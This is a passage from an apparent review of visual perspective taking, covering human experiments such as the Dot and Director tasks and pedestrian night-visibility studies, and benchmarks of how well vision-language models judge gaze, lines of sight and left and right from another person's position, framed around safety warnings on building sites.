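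The best evidence for the attention account may be a study cited in *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task*, in which a desk fan seen from the side caused about as much interference as a man in profile. People learn to follow arrows because other people use them to point things out, so an arrow might suggest a person's intention, but it is hard to say the same of a fan. The paper's own experiments tested schoolchildren, adults and children who had recently gained their sight on a much simpler version of the task. They found no interference, which is evidence against the view that perspective taking is automatic.

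On the other side, *Egocentrism and Automatic Perspective Taking in Children and Adults* tested 136 people, some as young as 6, on a task with another person in it and a logically equivalent task without one. The task without a person produced less interference. *Patterns of multiple brain network activation in dot perspective task* scanned 82 adults and found that the avatar, unlike an arrow, engaged parts of the brain network that people use to think about other minds. The scan result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because seeing a human figure might engage those areas even if they don't cause the delay.

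*A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes an experiment in which Gardner and colleagues left out the word "you" before each picture, so that participants didn't know the task had anything to do with perspectives. The interference was no longer significant. This result is harder for both camps to explain, because the interference should have persisted whether the figure simply drew attention to one side or people automatically worked out what others see.

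Pesimena and Soranzo (2022), in *Both the domain-general and the mentalising processes affect visual perspective taking*, compared cues that had only social features with cues that were also directional, and concluded that both processes contribute. That fits the mixed results better than either account alone. The safest reading is that adults can pick up what another person sees with little effort when the task has made perspectives relevant, but it is doubtful whether they do so otherwise.

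The barrier version is directly relevant to safety because an observer who considers only which way a worker is facing will wrongly conclude that the worker has seen a truck behind a stack of pallets.

### The Director Task

Boaz Keysar and colleagues tested whether adults use what they know about another person's view when acting on that person's words. The participant and a second person, the director, sat on opposite sides of a set of open shelves. Some compartments were closed on the director's side, so only the participant could see what was in them.

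Suppose the shelves hold three candles, and the smallest is in a closed compartment. When the director says, "Move the small candle," the participant should move the middle-sized one. Reaching for the smallest is an egocentric error. In a comparison trial, the experimenters put an unrelated object, such as a toy, in the closed compartment instead, to check that participants follow the instruction correctly when no smaller candle is there.

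Adults often make this error, and children are generally more egocentric still. To find out why, Nicholas Epley and colleagues tracked the eye movements of both groups as they followed a director's instructions (*Perspective taking in children and adults*, 2004). The eye movements suggested that adults at first interpreted an instruction just as egocentrically as children did, but were better at correcting themselves.

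Correcting egocentric bias takes time and effort. A companion set of studies, *Perspective taking as egocentric anchoring and adjustment* (2004), found that adults' bias grew under time pressure and shrank when they had an incentive to be accurate. The bias may therefore be stronger in people who have only a second or two to judge whether a worker has noticed a truck.

*Error rate on the director's task* divides the task into three steps to find out where people go wrong. The listener has to work out what the director can see, keep it in mind, and use it when choosing an object. There is fairly strong evidence that people go wrong at the last step. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* describes how Keysar and colleagues tried to make the director's ignorance obvious. They had participants hide the competing object in an opaque bag themselves and take a turn as director,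 and they even gave the director a false belief about what was in the bag. None of this made the listeners more successful. In later work by Legg and colleagues, making the director's view easier to work out didn't help either.

An adult can know that the director can't see the object and still reach for it. The invented Model D, which could identify what the worker saw but warned anyway, may be making the same kind of mistake.

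Some psychologists doubt that the task tests how people reason about other minds. Adults also make these errors when the instructions replace the director's point of view with a rule, such as not to choose anything in front of a panel. Part of the difficulty must therefore be ignoring a visible object that fits the description. *Error rate on the director's task* reports that the need to take another person's perspective also affects the error rate.

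### Pedestrians who think drivers can see them

Reaching for the wrong candle is harmless, but a similar mistake on a dark road might hurt someone. In a 1970 study by Allen and colleagues, 87 percent of drivers who had hit a pedestrian at night said they had had difficulty seeing the person, and 23 percent said they heard the impact before they saw anyone. *The Effects of Headlight Intensity and Clothing Contrast* (Rosenberg, 2010) covers that study, along with others on whether pedestrians know how hard they are to see.

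Allen and colleagues had people stand at the roadside at night and start a stopwatch when they were certain that the driver of an approaching car could see them. Other participants rode in the car and started a stopwatch when they first saw the pedestrian. More than 95 percent of the pedestrians overestimated their visibility, some by a factor of three. Shinar repeated the experiment in 1984 with different headlights and clothing. Pedestrians estimated on average that drivers could see them from 202 metres away, but the actual distance was 162 metres.

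The gap was wider in a 2004 study by Tyrrell, Wood and Carberry. Pedestrians believed that drivers could recognise them from 135 metres away, but drivers in a parallel study responded at 77 metres. A car at 60 kilometres per hour takes three and a half seconds to cover the difference, during which the pedestrian wrongly believes that the driver knows they are there.

Rosenberg's own experiment tested what people base these estimates on. Forty-eight students walked towards and away from a parked car with its high beams on, and stopped where they thought a driver could just recognise them as a pedestrian. Each student did this in their own clothes, in black, in white and in a reflective vest. They estimated an average of 70 metres in black and a little under 100 in white or in the vest. They knew that black clothing made them harder to see, but not how much harder. In an earlier test on a closed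 course, drivers had noticed pedestrians in black at an average of less than 13 metres. The comparison is rough because that average included low beams, but the difference in headlights is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

Rosenberg had also covered the headlights with filters for three of the four groups, without telling the participants. The average estimate was 70 metres when the filter blocked 97 percent of the light, compared with 91 metres with no filter. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Rosenberg took this to mean that pedestrians don't use the strength of the headlights to judge how visible they are to drivers. With only 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Even so, the average estimate was only about a fifth lower with nearly all the light blocked.

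Cyclists similarly tend to expect a fluorescent vest to help drivers see them at night. In *Cyclist visibility at night* (2010), drivers on a closed road recognised 15 percent of cyclists wearing one, 50 percent of those in a reflective vest, and 90 percent of those who wore a reflective vest with reflectors on their ankles and knees.

Pedestrians probably make this mistake because they don't know enough about night vision, rather than because they forget about the driver. Rosenberg's explanation makes it sound like a failure of perspective taking. Pedestrians' eyes are used to the dark and the approaching headlights are obvious to them, while light from the car keeps the driver's eyes from fully adapting. Pedestrians seem to assume that the driver's experience is like their own. However, Massive Science reports on an experiment in which people who had heard a 90-minute lecture on night vision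 gave estimates 56 percent lower than people who hadn't.

The experiments also measured beliefs rather than behaviour. A pedestrian who expects to be seen from 135 metres may be more willing to step into the road, but no participant had to cross in front of a moving car.

### Giving the human tasks to a model

Researchers have since made versions of the rotating-figure experiments and the Director Task for models, but a model's score can't be interpreted in the same way as a person's. One reason is that textbooks and websites describe the classic three-mountains, cat-and-dog card and turtle tasks along with their answers, so a model may have learned the answers from text. A fair test needs new scenes, with enough different angles that answering with the opposite of the camera's view is often wrong. It also needs a separate score for each angle because, as the 4-year-olds' results show, always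 answering from one's own view can beat guessing if the two views coincide in some scenes.

A model that scores 35 percent does not have the understanding of a 4-year-old. Children pass level-1 tasks before level-2 tasks, so a child who can tell how the numeral reads from the other side of the table can almost certainly tell whether someone there can see it. A model trained on captions and pictures may not learn these abilities in that order, so an engineer who needs to know whether it can judge lines of sight has to test that directly.

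Response times are even harder to apply to models. Adults' response times suggest that they imagine turning themselves into the other person's position, but a model produces each word in roughly the same time whatever the picture shows. Experimenters can instead check whether the model's accuracy falls as the figure turns. A fall would show which scenes the model is more likely to get wrong, but not that it rotates anything, because some angles may be rarer in its training pictures.

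The Director Task suits models better than tasks that measure response time, because it records which object the listener chooses. But it can't show whether the same model would consider a person's view when judging the danger from a truck. The director's instructions give the listener a reason to think about what the director can see, and a safety prompt may not give the model a similar reason. Matching adult performance wouldn't prove that a model is safe, since adults often make egocentric errors on this task.

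The road experiments raise a different problem, which is how to label the test pictures. Testing whether a model can tell if a driver sees a pedestrian at night requires a correct answer for each picture. A person who labels the pictures by looking at them may overestimate how well the driver can see the pedestrian, just as the pedestrians did, and a model that makes the same mistake will be marked correct. For scenes like these, the answers have to come from measurements of the distances at which real drivers noticed pedestrians.

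## Model tests of what a person can see

To judge whether a worker can see a truck, a model has to work out which way the worker is looking and whether anything blocks the view. Prunty and colleagues describe this as a fairly simple computation that people do quickly, so it might seem the easiest kind of perspective taking for a model to learn.

Researchers began testing whether models can tell what a person sees in 2024. The 3D-PC benchmark used real scenes overlaid with dots and arrows to test models on lines of sight and the depth order of objects. Gao and colleagues used scenes with jars, and Góral and colleagues released the first of their Isle datasets.

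### A toy figure and one object

Góral and colleagues followed these with Isle-Brick-V2, a set of 144 matched toy photographs. It uses nine pairs, each with a Lego figure and an object such as a cat, a chair or a computer monitor. For each pair, they placed the object on each of four sides of the figure, turned the figure towards or away from it, and photographed the scene from surface level and from above. They took new photographs because models may have seen pictures from the web during training.

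Nine models answered the seven questions about each photograph in their own words. Two of the questions used compass directions, with north at the top of the picture. If a model gave two directions and only one was right, it got half a point. These are the scores of four of the models, in percent:

| Question | GPT-4o | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3-4B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
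| How many objects are there? | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 33 |
| How many figures are there? | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 33 |
| Are they on the same surface? | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 50 |
| In which compass direction is the object from the figure? | 99 | 96 | 90 | 97 | 34 |
| Which compass direction is the figure facing? | 73 | 65 | 56 | 47 | 29 |
| Does the figure see the object? | 88 | 59 | 56 | 54 | 50 |
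| Where is the object from the figure's perspective? | 59 | 40 | 35 | 38 | 32 |

The models recognised almost everything in the photographs but were poor at telling what the figure could see. The figure sees the object in exactly half the photographs, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50 percent. The margin of error is about 8 points, and GPT-4o was the only one of the nine models that clearly did better than guessing. Claude 3 Sonnet scored lowest, at 39 percent, partly because it answered for 39 photographs that a toy can't really see, although the question included an instruction to assume that the figure could.

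Góral and colleagues class the last question as level 2, but a model could answer it just by knowing whether the figure saw the object. The figure always either faces the object or has its back to it, and the answer key lists either "front" or "back" for every photograph, so the model could answer "front" if the figure saw the object and "back" if it didn't. GPT-4o would have scored 88 percent by applying this rule to its own answers about whether the figure saw the object, but it scored 59 percent. All nine models often said an object was to the figure's left or right when it was behind the figure.

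Several models also favoured one compass direction regardless of the photograph. Claude 3 Sonnet nearly always answered that the figure was facing west. GPT-4 Turbo usually answered east, sometimes south, and never north or west.

Góral and colleagues looked for the cause of GPT-4 Turbo's bias using 36 of the scenes. When they removed the object, the model answered "east" 31 times. Enlarging the figure didn't help, and when they marked N, E, S and W on the pictures, the model still answered "east" 27 times. It also answered "east" for all eight photographs of a real person. Clutter, small details and the toy are therefore unlikely to explain the bias. A model judging safety with this bias would treat nearly everyone on a site as facing the same way.

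### Why knowing the direction was not enough

Two of the other answers determine whether the figure sees the object. If the object is west of the figure and the figure is facing west, the figure sees it. The models were good at locating the object but bad at telling which way the figure faced, so that weakness might seem to explain their errors about what the figure sees.

To test this, Góral and colleagues told the models which way the figure was facing and again asked whether the figure saw the object. Every model located the object at least 80 percent of the time, and a model that used the added information properly should have been right about as often as it located the object. But the scores improved only marginally.

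The models may have had both facts and failed to combine them. The question "does it see the object?" doesn't mention comparing two directions, so a model may answer from a general impression of the picture. The hint may also have been hard to use. In a photograph taken from surface level, the top of the picture shows the background, so a model has to work out that "north" means away from the camera.

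The scores in the table also suggest that some models fail to combine the object's location with the direction the figure faces. Gemini Robotics-ER got the facing direction right 65 percent of the time. If it always located the object correctly, spread its facing errors evenly over the three wrong directions, and combined the two answers correctly, it would be right in 65 percent of the photographs where the figure faces the object. It would be right in 88 percent of those where the figure faces away, because two of the three wrong directions still lead to the correct answer, "no". The average is 76 percent, well above its actual score of 59 percent. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 82 percent, slightly below its actual 88 percent. This is only a rough guide because the real errors were not spread evenly, but it suggests that GPT-4o combined the two facts much better than Gemini Robotics-ER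 did.

Isle-Brick-V2 has no barriers, so it can't show whether a model would notice that a stack of pallets blocks someone's view. The models tested on it date from 2024 and 2025, but newer models still make mistakes about visibility. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated home. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82 percent, GPT-6 Astra scored 75 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 53 percent.

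### Head direction and eye direction

A person can face one thing and look at another. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models judge where someone is looking by the head or the eyes. They took 1,360 photographs of a man sitting at a table and looking at one of two, three or four objects on it. The models had to choose from a list which object he was looking at.

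The photographs covered three conditions. In the natural condition, the man turned his head however he liked. In the congruent condition, he pointed his head and eyes at the same object. In the incongruent condition, he kept his head still and moved his eyes from one object to the next, so those photographs differed only in the eyes.

In the natural condition, the percentages of correct answers were:

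| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 88 | 76 |
| Gaze-LLE, a specialist gaze model | 78 | 67 | 47 |
| Moondream2, using its built-in gaze function | 78 | 58 | 41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 46 | 31 |
| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 25 |

The 59 human participants saw different photographs, from a pilot study with two actresses, but these were probably about as difficult. GPT-4o scored 58, 43 and 33 percent on the pilot photographs and 65, 41 and 30 percent on the later ones. In an earlier round, 94 of 111 models did not do significantly better than guessing.

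GPT-5.2 was right in 45 percent of the congruent photographs and 28 percent of the incongruent ones. When only the man's eyes had moved, it gave the same answer for the whole set of photographs 58 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent by chance. Zhang, Feng and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B effectively ignored the eyes. GPT-4o used them a little but relied mainly on the head.

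Relying on head direction explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.2 got more than half of the congruent photographs wrong, even though head direction alone is enough to answer those correctly. It is therefore bad at judging where a head is pointing, as well as insensitive to the eyes.

Higher image resolution didn't improve GPT-5.2's score on a sample of 100 photographs. It scored 39 percent at the usual resolution, 34 percent at twice the width and height, and 39 percent at a resolution slightly above that. Instructions to find the eyes and trace the line of sight made no significant difference for most models. But the prompts prohibited written reasoning, so the study may underestimate what the models could do if allowed to reason at more length.

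Specialist gaze models can make the same mistake. Gaze-LLE matches human accuracy on GazeFollow, a widely used collection of everyday photographs in which the direction of the head is usually enough to tell where someone is looking. In the incongruent photographs, it found the right object only 16 percent of the time, worse than guessing. After Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained it on some of their own photographs, its score on the rest rose to 34 percent. They take this as evidence that the bias comes from training data with too few heads and eyes pointing in different directions. But they split the photographs at random, so the same people appeared in training and testing, and the improvement might be smaller for people the model hasn't seen.

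### Finding where people look in everyday photographs

Other studies measure how well models locate what someone is looking at in ordinary scenes, a task called gaze following. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (May 2026) compared general models with specialist gaze models on existing collections of photographs and video. For gaze following, they marked a person's head with a box and asked for the coordinates of the point the person was looking at. In a second task, they marked two people and asked whether one was looking at the other's face.

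Prompting made a large difference to gaze following. With a basic prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's estimates of gaze direction were off by 48.5 degrees on average. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the error to 36 degrees. Also listing what to consider, such as the person's activity, head, eyes and possible targets, reduced it to 33.5 degrees, and adding two worked examples reduced it to 31. None of these changes improved its answers about whether one person was looking at another's face.

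Training helped much more. The table gives results for subsets of about 1,000 examples. The distance error treats the picture as one unit wide and one unit high. The F1 score, for the question about faces, combines how many of a model's "yes" answers were right with how many of the true cases it found:

| Model | Distance error | Angular error | F1, looking at a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTGS, a specialist gaze model | 0.096 | 11.0° | 0.85 |
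| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on gaze | 0.107 | 14.2° | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.131 | 16.4° | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 0.164 | 22.4° | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before that training | 0.211 | 29.9° | 0.71 |

An error of 16.4 degrees is large on a building site. If a worker is looking across the picture at something 10 metres away, the error puts the target almost 3 metres off, which could be enough to confuse the truck with the barrier beside it. The specialist's error of 11 degrees would put the target about 2 metres off.

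Judging safety often requires knowing only whether the worker is looking at one particular hazard. The question about faces is more like that task, and the general models scored closer to the specialist on it. But half the pairs of people were true cases, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 score of 0.67, and the untrained Qwen model scored barely better, at 0.71.

In *VL4Gaze*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on gaze, using questions and answers that a larger Qwen model wrote about the GazeFollow photographs. Training cut the distance error by 76 percent. In the study by Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, training cut the same model's error on GazeFollow by 67 percent compared with the basic prompt, but by only 49 percent compared with the best prompt. Part of the benefit of training may therefore come from teaching the model what the task requires, which a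 good prompt can also do.

More recent general models are better at this, but a small model trained on gaze can still beat them. In *LookAnything* (November 2026), Tang, Zhou and colleagues compared 33 vision-language models with their own 2-billion-parameter model, which they trained on 303,000 questions and answers about gaze. Asked to choose from a list what a person was looking at, their model scored 76 percent, Gemini 3.7 Flash 61 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent. The Qwen model they had started from scored 39 percent. Asked which of four directions a person was looking in, relative to the camera, their model scored 86 percent, Gemini 3.7 Flash 79 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 57 percent.

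Tang and colleagues also included questions about people who were looking at something outside the picture, where the right response was to decline to name a target. Their model did so 93 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 67 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 63 percent. On a building-site camera, a model that invents a target inside the picture might conclude that a worker has noticed a truck when the worker is watching a crane out of frame.

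These improvements don't show that models have learned to use the eyes. Gaze-LLE did as well as people on everyday photographs but failed when the man's head and eyes pointed in different directions, so a general model could also score well on the everyday photographs by following the head.

### Three possible causes of a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers that a worker can see a truck when the worker can't. The model may have misjudged which way the worker is facing, missed pallets blocking the view, or judged both correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. All three errors lead to the same "yes", so a tester can't tell from the answer which one occurred.

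The existing tests only partly separate these causes. In Isle-Brick-V2, nothing stands between the figure and the object, so a blocked view can't explain the errors. The hint about facing direction removes most of the need to work out the direction from the figure, so the remaining errors suggest that models, at least those older ones, have trouble combining the facts. The study of heads and eyes tests only whether models can read direction, since every object on the table is in plain view.

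Yin and colleagues found signs of the opposite problem in a newer model. When they gave GPT-6 Astra an exact written record of the objects and camera positions, its score rose from 75 to 95 percent on visibility questions and from 65 to 85 percent on questions about blocked views. This suggests that the model had more trouble reading the scene than reasoning about it. But each rise amounts to only four more correct answers out of 20. The record also contained far more information than Góral and colleagues' hint, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

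A fuller test would give the model four separate prompts about the same scene. The first would ask which way the worker is looking, the second what stands between the worker and the truck, and the third whether the worker can see the truck. The fourth would repeat the third question but supply the correct answers to the first two. A model that still got the fourth wrong would be failing to combine the facts. The scenes would need to include workers facing the truck from behind a barrier and workers facing away with nothing in between. Otherwise, a model could succeed by looking only at which way people face.

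### Head up, eyes on a phone

A worker reading a message on a phone at chest height may keep their head up and lower only their eyes. If a truck approaches from the front, their head points at the truck while they read. A model that relies on head direction would misclassify the worker as watching the truck and might not give a warning. Zhang, Feng and colleagues didn't photograph this situation, but their results in the incongruent condition suggest that models would often get it wrong.

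A site camera makes the problem worse because the eyes are so small in the picture. If a camera records 1,920 pixels across and has a 90-degree field of view, the picture covers a width of 20 metres at a distance of 10 metres, or 96 pixels per metre. The visible part of an eye is about 3 centimetres wide, so it takes up about three pixels, too few to show where the eye is pointing. The worker's head is several times larger, so the model has to rely on the head's direction, which is misleading here.

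The phone might help, because people tend to look at things in their hands and a model may have learned this from its training pictures. But if the model relies on this pattern, it will give a false alarm when a worker is holding a phone but watching the truck.

The choice of question also matters. The correct answer to "Can the worker see the truck?" is "yes" even while the worker is reading the message, so a model that answers correctly may still fail to warn them.

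A matched pair of photographs could test this case, with the worker looking at the phone in one and at the truck in the other. For *VB*, Tripathi (2026) built 100 similar sets of photographs and questions, 20 of them about gaze, such as whether a man is clearly looking at a laptop screen. Most of the sets concern what is visible to the camera. Across all 100, when GPT-4o was right about the original photograph, it was also right about the changed one 80 percent of the time. The figure was 66 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

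Tripathi also let the models answer that they couldn't tell. For a worker whose eyes are three pixels wide, that is often the correct answer, and a cautious safety judge would then warn the worker as if they hadn't seen the truck. But a model that gives this answer too often will cause many false alarms. GPT-5 gave it for 78 of 300 questions, although a careful person could have answered all of them from the photograph.

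## Model tests of how things look and where they lie from another position

A model may correctly work out that a worker can see a truck and still name the wrong side in a warning. Level-2 questions are about which side of a person something is on and how it looks to them. Researchers have tested models on these questions with cards, figures, shelves and photographs, and many models scored well below chance. A score that low means the model is consistently using a wrong method, and its wrong answers often show which one.

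### A monkey behind a card

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called FlipSet. In every image, a white card with a few black characters on it stands upright on a wooden floor, facing the camera, and a plush monkey sits behind it. The model has to say what the monkey sees on the card. If the card reads 81, the options are 18 (counted as correct), 81 (the camera's view), 78 (similar in appearance to the correct answer) and 87 (unrelated). The 28 cards range from single letters to strings such as W819, and each model answered every card 12 times with the options in different orders.

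Of the 103 models, 91 percent scored below 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The average score was 9 percent and the best was 34 percent. The models gave the camera's view in 76 percent of all answers, which is about five-sixths of the wrong ones. They ranged from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and none belonged to the GPT, Gemini or Claude families.

The test's answer key is wrongly based on the writing appearing upside down to the monkey, as it would to someone sitting across a table from a card lying flat. The card stands upright and the monkey faces its back, so a real animal there would see blank paper or, if the ink showed through, a mirror image. This hardly matters for 81, which reads as 18 whether upside down or mirrored, but q becomes b upside down and p when mirrored. In one model's reasoning, q would look like p from the opposite side, and this was marked wrong.

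Lookalike options made up only 8 percent of all answers, so they can't explain most of the errors. But the flaw may have added to the camera-view answers. A model that concluded the monkey sees only the back of the card had no correct option, and may have settled for what was written on the card.

To find out which skill the models lacked, Wang and colleagues gave 24 of them two simpler tasks with the same pictures. In one, the model had to recognise that the monkey's view differs from the camera's, but not say how. In the other, it had to rotate the characters, with nobody's viewpoint involved. The models averaged 90 percent on recognising the difference, 26 percent on rotation and 10 percent on the full question.

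If a model had both skills and used them together, its score on the full question should be roughly the product of its other two scores. Using the average scores, that product is 0.90 × 0.26, or about 24 percent. Twenty-two of the 24 models scored below their own product, and the median model scored about half of it. Wang and colleagues concluded that models have the component skills but fail to combine them.

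That conclusion holds for only some of the models. The average score on rotation was 26 percent, about what guessing gives, so most models had little skill at rotation to combine with other skills. The better evidence comes from the few that could rotate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B always recognised that the views differed and got half of the rotations right, but answered only 34 percent of the monkey questions correctly. InternVL2.5-38B got 51 percent of the rotations and 31 percent of the monkey questions right.

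FlipSet also tests only one change of view, a half-turn, so a model could pass by learning to flip everything.

### A figure turned to every angle

Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, in versions dated from July 2024 to April 2025, at angular disparities around the full circle. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answer fairly directly, while o4-mini and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pictures show a room from above, with a person in the middle and a number or letter on the floor. At an angular disparity of 0 degrees, the person's left and right match the picture's, and at 180 degrees they are reversed. In a pilot, the models struggled to tell which way the person was looking, so Prunty and colleagues added an arrow along the line of sight.

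Test 1 is a level-1 test. The symbol lies in front of the person or behind them, and the task is to identify which, or whether the person can see it. In Test 2, the symbol lies ahead of the person and slightly to one side. The task is to identify the number or letter the person sees, or whether it is on their left or right. Test 3 puts one symbol on each side, with questions such as what the person sees on their left. Answering requires choosing the correct symbol and reading it from the person's position. Each test used 3,000 pictures.

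Each cell below gives four percentages of correct answers, for disparities of 0–45, 45–90, 90–135 and 135–180 degrees:

| Question | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: Can the person see the symbol? | 40, 60, 68, 74 | 70, 67, 74, 78 | 99, 81, 83, 98 | 77, 79, 77, 75 |
| Test 1: Is it in front or behind? | 57, 55, 52, 52 | 79, 72, 70, 75 | 99, 82, 84, 97 | 74, 76, 75, 74 |
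| Test 2: What symbol does the person see? | 82, 51, 21, 7 | 31, 28, 34, 54 | 45, 28, 32, 57 | 60, 37, 33, 72 |
| Test 2: Is it on their left or right? | 72, 53, 43, 25 | 78, 59, 44, 19 | 86, 66, 63, 80 | 61, 56, 50, 66 |
| Test 3: What do they see on one side? | 75, 36, 12, 2 | 75, 42, 17, 2 | 80, 47, 25, 28 | 77, 52, 27, 31 |

Guessing would give 50 percent on both questions in Test 1 and on left or right, and about 25 percent in Test 3.

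GPT-4o's accuracy on left and right fell from 78 percent when the person's view nearly matched the picture to 19 percent when it was nearly opposite. A model would produce this pattern if it made a reference-frame error, giving left and right as they appear in the picture instead of as the person sees them. Because of the same error, both GPT-4o models scored 2 percent at the widest angles in Test 3.

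The two reasoning models showed a different pattern in Test 2, scoring best when the person faced the same way as the viewer or the opposite way, and worst at angles in between. In Test 3, their scores started high, fell to about chance beyond 90 degrees, and barely recovered as the view became fully opposite.

Some of these errors come from misreading the direction the person faces. In a control task, the models had to name the colour of the wall straight ahead of the person. Even with the arrow, o3 was right in 72 percent of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 40 percent. Excluding pictures in which the person faced a corner raised o3's accuracy to 80 percent but GPT-4o-mini's to only 44 percent.

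In the first column of angles, where the person's view nearly matched the picture, o4-mini named the symbol correctly only 45 percent of the time in Test 2, although it read 89 percent of upright symbols in another control task and scored 80 percent at the same angles in the harder Test 3. It could evidently read the symbols, so it probably turned some of them upside down when it didn't need to. All four models were instructed to watch for numbers that read as 6 or 9 depending on the angle, which may have encouraged this.

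### The mirror rule

People are slowest when the other person is fully opposite, but o3 and o4-mini had more difficulty in Test 2 with the cases in between. Prunty and colleagues attribute this to a mirror rule, in which the models keep left and right if the person faces the same way as the viewer and swap them if the person faces the opposite way. For symbols, the same rule turns a 6 into a 9.

In Test 2, the symbol is never more than 30 degrees to either side of the person's straight ahead. If the person faces the right-hand edge of the picture, the symbol is on the right of the picture whether it is on the person's left or right. Copying the symbol's side in the picture always gives "right", swapping it always gives "left", and each answer is correct in half of the pictures. The same is true for any disparity between 30 and 150 degrees, so a model with only the mirror rule should score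 50 percent in the two middle ranges and do better at both ends.

o3 comes close to that, with 61, 56, 50 and 66 percent. Its true ability may be slightly higher, because it sometimes ignored the permitted answers: in one control task, 11 percent of its left-or-right replies were invalid. o4-mini scored 66 and 63 percent in the middle ranges, so it must sometimes do more than copy or swap. The mirror rule is a good account of the shape of its results but not of all its correct answers.

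An earlier experiment gave a model the rule directly. Leonard, Woodard and Murray (2024), in *Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems*, showed GPT-4o a figure and a cube at eight angles and asked whether the cube was on the figure's left or right. They then tried a step-by-step prompt, in which one step told the model to swap left and right if the figure was facing the camera. Accuracy improved a great deal at 180 degrees but not at the angles between 90 and 180. The experiment was small, with 16 types of picture per task, each repeated ten times, but it shows that the mirror rule can produce correct answers at 180 degrees without improving accuracy at nearby angles.

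Leonard and colleagues also found that when the prompt didn't list the possible answers, GPT-4o often answered "E" for an M or a W seen from the side. Both letters look like an E when turned sideways, so this answer suggests that GPT-4o was describing the shape in the picture without mentally rotating it. Scores for reading symbols at these angles therefore partly measure how well a model reads sideways writing, which makes the left-or-right scores cleaner evidence.

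A correct answer at 180 degrees is therefore weak evidence that a model has imagined the other person's view. Rim, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-IQ*, found a similar pattern in a task without people. Leading models often gave the correct number of blocks in a stack but failed simpler questions that the count would normally depend on, such as those about the stack's layers and columns.

### A director behind the shelves

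In the rotating-figure task, every question states whose view it is about. Prunty and colleagues' version of the Director Task tests whether a model can apply another person's view while doing something else. As in the human version, some of the 16 cells are closed on the director's side. The director asks for an item, such as the rightmost blue one "from my point of view", and the model replies with the position of its cell. In other trials the director says "from your point of view", so a model can't succeed by always swapping left and right.

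A model can make the usual egocentric error of choosing an item that the director can't see, and it can also use its own left and right instead of the director's. The next table separates the two mistakes and gives the percentage of correct answers when the director spoke from their own point of view and used a word such as "topmost" or "leftmost". The last column is calculated from the coefficients of Prunty and colleagues' statistical model.

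| Model | No hidden rival, top or bottom | No hidden rival, left or right | Hidden rival, top or bottom | Hidden rival, left or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63 | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 29 | 15 | 12 |
| o4-mini | 94 | 19 | 39 | 6 |
| o3 | 97 | 97 | 51 | 25 |

Averaged over both kinds of word, o3's score fell from 97 to 37 percent when the director's view of a rival item was blocked. o3 handled left and right well on their own, since the director is always exactly opposite and the two only need to be swapped. But it often failed to rule out items the director couldn't see. When the director's requests also included sizes or plain descriptions, and left and right were excluded, its score still fell from 98 to 59 percent.

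Prunty and colleagues also wrote each grid out as text, with the hidden cells marked as blocked. Across the four models, again excluding left and right, accuracy fell from 95 to 42 percent with text and from 74 to 29 percent with pictures, so poor reading of the pictures can't be the main cause of the drop.

o4-mini's results are the most revealing. With the rotating figure it answered 80 percent of left-or-right questions correctly when the person was nearly opposite. With the director, who was exactly opposite, it managed 19 percent. Its wrong choices tended to lie on the side that matched its own left or right. It had a working swap and mostly failed to use it when the task was to pick out an object.

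None of these four models is current. In November 2026, Yin and colleagues gave newer models a set of tasks that included changing reference frames, and the models still made perceptual errors. Their tasks differ from Prunty and colleagues', so the results can't show how much models have improved.

### Photographs of people and rooms

Scenes made of symbols on a floor are easy to control but look little like a building site. *ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,700 multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs and scans of real rooms. About half are posed from the camera's viewpoint, and the rest from the viewpoint of a person in the picture or of someone standing at a given place. GPT-4o scored 35 percent overall and Gemini 2.0 Flash 33 percent, compared with 26 percent for guessing.

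The abstract reports that models do better from the camera's perspective than from a person's, but in the results they averaged 33 percent in the camera frame and 36 percent from other viewpoints. These averages are weak evidence of which frame is easier, because the questions weren't matched. For example, the camera-frame questions about where one object lies relative to another came from room scans, while the equivalent questions about people came from photographs.

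When asked which way a person was facing relative to the camera, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 13 percent of the time, half the rate expected from guessing. It may have answered in the person's frame of reference, the opposite of a camera bias, but Li and colleagues don't break down the wrong answers, so this is unconfirmed.

Another of their tasks comes closer to testing only the change of viewpoint. The model sees several images of a room and then a question such as "If you stand at the bookshelf facing the window, where is the sofa?" In their example, the window is 3 metres straight ahead of someone standing at the bookshelf, and the sofa is 1 metre ahead and 2 metres to the right. The sofa is therefore 63 degrees clockwise from straight ahead, which the answer key records as "front-right". GPT-4o scored 27 percent on these questions and Gemini 2.0 Flash 22 percent, and no model without special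 training exceeded 33 percent. The models did about as well as guessing, even though the question states which viewpoint to use.

### The same picture in two frames

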